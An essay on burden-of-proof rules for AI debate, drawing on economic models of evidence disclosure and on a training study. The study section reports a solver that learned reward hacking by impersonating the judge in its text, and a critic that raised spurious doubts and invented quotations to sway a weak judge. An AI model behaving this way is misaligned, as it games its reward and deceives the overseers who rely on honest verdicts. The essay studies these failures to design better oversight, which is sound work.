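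A simplified calculation shows how this leads to a burden of proof. Suppose the judge starts at even odds on whether somebody serviced the gate. If somebody did, Debater B finds proof with probability 0.9. If nobody did, Debater A finds proof with probability 0.5. Neither can find proof of something false, and both disclose any proof they find. If neither produces any, the odds that nobody serviced the gate are

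(1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.9) = 5

to 1. The judge should therefore rule against B, the side more likely to have found proof if it was right. If both had the same chance, their silences would cancel out and the judge would have no reason to favour either.

When two copies of one model read the same file and neither offers proof, one copy's silence is often stronger evidence against its claim than the other's, even though both are equally informed in the ordinary sense. One copy may need to prove that an event happened and the other that it didn't, and the chance of finding proof depends on the claim as well as on the debater.

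These chances also depend on the burden itself. In an example from Demougin and Fluet, a patient with limited evidence of negligence sues a doctor. If the court presumes negligence, a doctor with good evidence will pay to present it. Silence then suggests that the doctor has none, which makes the presumption reasonable. If the court instead expects more from the patient, the doctor has no need to answer even with good evidence, so silence reveals little and the court can reasonably reject the claim. Each rule leads to behaviour that justifies it, so telling courts who has the burden can help them reach the better outcome. But Demougin and Fluet judge outcomes by how well they encourage people to take care, not by how often verdicts are correct.

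A debater with a word limit is in much the same position as the doctor. If the judge presumes that somebody serviced the gate, Debater B won't use space proving it, so a missing quotation is almost no evidence that the gate went unserviced. If the judge presumes that nobody serviced it, B will quote an entry whenever it finds one, so a missing quotation implies that B found none.

*Disclosure of evidence and resolution of disputes* (Sobel, 2009) analyses two bargainers who must pay to prove how strong their claims are. The burden rule determines which outcome occurs, but Sobel finds ambiguous results when comparing the social value of different rules, so the analysis gives no general answer about which side should have the burden.

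### Debate rules that minimise mistakes

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, ask which rules work best when there is room for very little evidence. In their example, two people disagree about which of two television channels is better. For each weekday, an expert has written a report naming the better channel. Both debaters have read all five reports, but the listener has read none.

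In the model, the listener wants to choose the channel that is better on at least three of the five days, but can hear only two reports in total. Debaters can't lie and can quote only reports that favour their own channel. The reports count equally, and knowing one doesn't help predict another. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of reports, and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many lead the listener to the wrong channel.

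| Procedure | Fewest possible mistakes, of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater quotes two reports | 4 |
| Both debaters quote one report at the same time | 5 |
| One debater quotes a report and the other then replies with one | 3 |

These figures assume the best rule for each procedure. If a lone speaker could win by quoting any two favourable reports, the listener would be wrong in all ten cases where exactly two days favour that speaker. The listener does better by requiring the two reports to come either from Monday to Wednesday or from Thursday and Friday. A speaker with three favourable days can always meet this requirement, but a speaker with exactly two can meet it in only four of the ten cases.

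When the debaters take turns, this rule makes only three mistakes:

| The opening debater quotes | The replying debater wins only by quoting |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Under this rule, Wednesday's report doesn't count as an answer to Monday's, even though the two are equally informative. A debater who could have quoted Tuesday would have done so, so quoting Wednesday implies that Tuesday favours the opponent. The listener should then be 75% confident in the opening debater's channel. The rule gives the wrong verdict in three cases. The opening debater wins wrongly when only Monday and Tuesday, or only Wednesday and Thursday, are favourable to them, and loses wrongly when only Monday, Wednesday and Friday are.

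People seem to reason similarly. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report would better answer Tuesday's, and 69% chose Wednesday's.

The model has an even better solution when debaters can make claims without proving them. The opening debater names three days that favour their channel, and the replying debater wins only by quoting a report that contradicts one of them. The listener never decides wrongly and needs to hear at most one report, because a debater with three favourable days can name them safely, while one with fewer has to include a false claim that the opponent can disprove. Asking Debater B for a log entry that disproves Debater A's claim about maintenance works the same way.

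Two AI debaters with the same file roughly satisfy the assumption that both know everything, and the tool keeps their quotations genuine. The other assumptions, such as a list of five equally important reports, are less realistic. In the dam debate, one inspection might outweigh everything else in the file, and two documents might rely on the same witness. The perfect rule also fails if the opponent has no document to disprove a false claim, as when the mechanic never recorded the March service.

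The best rules may also be hard to put into a judge's instructions. In another example, Glazer and Rubinstein consider debates about five capital cities, two of them in the Far East. If a rule for taking turns can only distinguish Far Eastern cities from the others, the best one makes seven mistakes. A rule that requires a single speaker to cite two cities from the same group makes only four. Taking turns therefore loses its advantage when the rule has to be simple. Glazer and Rubinstein say they don't intend their example as a general theory of debates.

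### What happened when debaters were trained

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives some evidence of how AI debaters adapt to a judge. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with rewards based on the verdicts of a smaller, untrained judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debates, a second copy of the solver criticised the solution before the judge gave its verdict.

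The baseline solver soon learned reward hacking, or winning approval without being right. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or an opponent. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy also peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. A solver rewarded from an answer key reached 77.3%. How long the peak lasted matters more than its height, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

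The critic also adapted during training. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early on it often did. But its reward was the share of the judge's votes that went against the solver, and by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It found genuine gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real.

These quibbles seldom won a majority, but they sometimes won a few votes. The team sampled eight verdicts on each debate and gave the solver a reward equal to the fraction in its favour, with the rest going to the critic. A critic that turned two of the eight votes against a correct solution scored 0.25, whereas a majority verdict would have given it zero. Averaging gives training a smoother signal, but it also rewards raising doubt, much as a coin toss does in the confusion example.

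The critic behaved worse with a weaker judge. When the team stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution and claim that the solver had misread the question. A program that checked quotations against the solution would catch the invented ones. Giving the solver a turn to reply brought the solver's accuracy close to the level it reached with the normal judge and no reply.

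*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that, with current models and methods, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. The word limits mentioned earlier prevented this but made the debates somewhat less clear. The paper also discusses a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms even as the solver's accuracy rose. It suggests that easier problems and limits on the solver's private reasoning may have contributed to the difference.

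None of this tested rules for the burden of proof. The judge had to name a winner according to whether the final answer was correct. Its instructions did place one burden on the solver, since a solution counted as incorrect if it cited an advanced result without proving it. But this rule applied with and without a critic, so the experiment can't show what effect it had. The closest test was a set of preliminary debates that allowed draws, which did no better than the baseline. The paper doesn't describe how draws were rewarded or how often they happened, so it's unclear whether the debaters were trying to get them.

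### Assigning burdens claim by claim

The judge could assign burdens as disputes arise instead of announcing one default for the whole debate. After the opening statements in the dam debate, the judge might tell the debaters, "I'll accept that somebody serviced the gate in March unless Debater A shows otherwise. I won't accept that an open gate would have slowed the rise until I see evidence of its capacity." Each debater then knows what it has to answer.

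Demougin and Fluet support a procedure like this for courts. In their model, a judge who announces during the proceedings how they will rule if nobody adds anything can reach the best outcome without general guidelines on the burden of proof. The announcement gives the party it disfavours a reason to disclose any evidence that helps its case, so that party's silence becomes informative. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, also finds that hearing two opposed parties beats relying on the arbitrator's own investigation, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof effectively.

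Announcing a default affects debaters only if they believe the judge will apply it. A judge who comes to think that nobody serviced the gate may not want to rule otherwise just because of an earlier announcement. Emons and Fluet (2019), in *Strategic communication with reporting costs*, discuss a crude way to make a burden credible, which is to refuse to hear one party. The other party then has to provide the information, and if it stays silent, the decision tends to favour the unheard party. A debate needn't go that far, because a program can record the announced default and apply it.

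Assigning burdens claim by claim doesn't remove the incentive to confuse, because the debater without the burden can still try to leave the claim unresolved. Suppose Debater A has to establish three points, all of them true, and Debater B can leave each unresolved with probability 0.3. If B's attempts are independent, A establishes all three with probability 0.7³ ≈ 34%. Judges should therefore avoid putting every burden on one side. They can also require a debater who objects to identify a particular step and give a reason to doubt it. B could still give poor reasons, but A would have something specific to answer.

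A weak judge may not know which claims are decisive, and announcing who bears the burden of proof on the wrong claim could waste the rest of the debate. The judge also has to make the announcement while both debaters still have a turn left. Trained debaters may also learn which kinds of argument lead the judge to assign the burden to their opponent. A developer would need to train debaters under this procedure to find out how much they exploit it.

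### Randomising the sides

Assigning answers at random keeps a debater from always having the side that the default favours. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes earlier training experiments in which debaters were assigned the incorrect answer half the time. This prevents a model from earning a higher reward just because of its position, and makes it harder for the judge to learn that one position is usually right.

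Tossing a coin before the debate to choose the default answer doesn't stop confusion, because the debaters know which answer it favours by the time they start arguing. In the earlier example, if the default is the wrong answer, its debater confuses the issue and the judge is right 40% of the time. If the default is the correct answer, its debater confuses the issue and the judge is right 90% of the time. The average is 65%, the same as when the judge tosses the coin after an unresolved debate, compared with 80% if neither debater caused confusion.

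Randomising the default is more useful as a test. A developer can run each question twice, telling the debaters about a different default each time, and count how often the verdict changes. Some verdicts would change by chance, so the developer also needs to repeat debates with the same default. If switching the default changes many more verdicts than repetition does, the default is determining verdicts that readers will attribute to the debate.

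### Who could have produced the evidence

The judge could instead put the burden on whichever side would be more likely to have evidence if it were right, such as Debater B in the dispute over the March service. The judge then wouldn't have to decide who caused any confusion.

*The War of Information* (Pesendorfer, 2006), a draft, models two equally informed advocates who incur costs to keep providing information. In this model, the best burden of proof favours the advocate with the higher costs. Two copies of a model with the same word limit may need different numbers of words to make their cases. Debater A might need to quote forty postponed repairs to show a pattern, while Debater B needs only one entry to show that somebody serviced the gate. The judge should then be more willing to accept A's claim without complete proof.

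Debaters can exploit this too. In some economic models, such as the one in Bhattacharya and Mukherjee's *Strategic information revelation when experts compete to influence* (2013), an informed expert can't misreport what it knows but can pretend to know nothing. An AI debater could similarly claim that its case would take too much space to prove. The judge should therefore base the burden on the kind of claim and how often debaters have found such evidence, rather than on what a debater says about its own difficulties.

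Even a well-placed burden shouldn't make the judge certain. In the earlier example, a log with no entry for the March service was twice as probable if the service never took place. Debater B's silence is equally strong evidence only if B would find and quote any such entry. If B overlooks a quarter of such entries, the probability that B quotes one falls from 0.6 to 0.45 if the service took place and from 0.2 to 0.15 if it didn't. B's silence is then only 0.85/0.55 ≈ 1.5 times as probable if the service never took place. A developer can estimate how often debaters overlook entries by planting some in test files and counting how many they quote.
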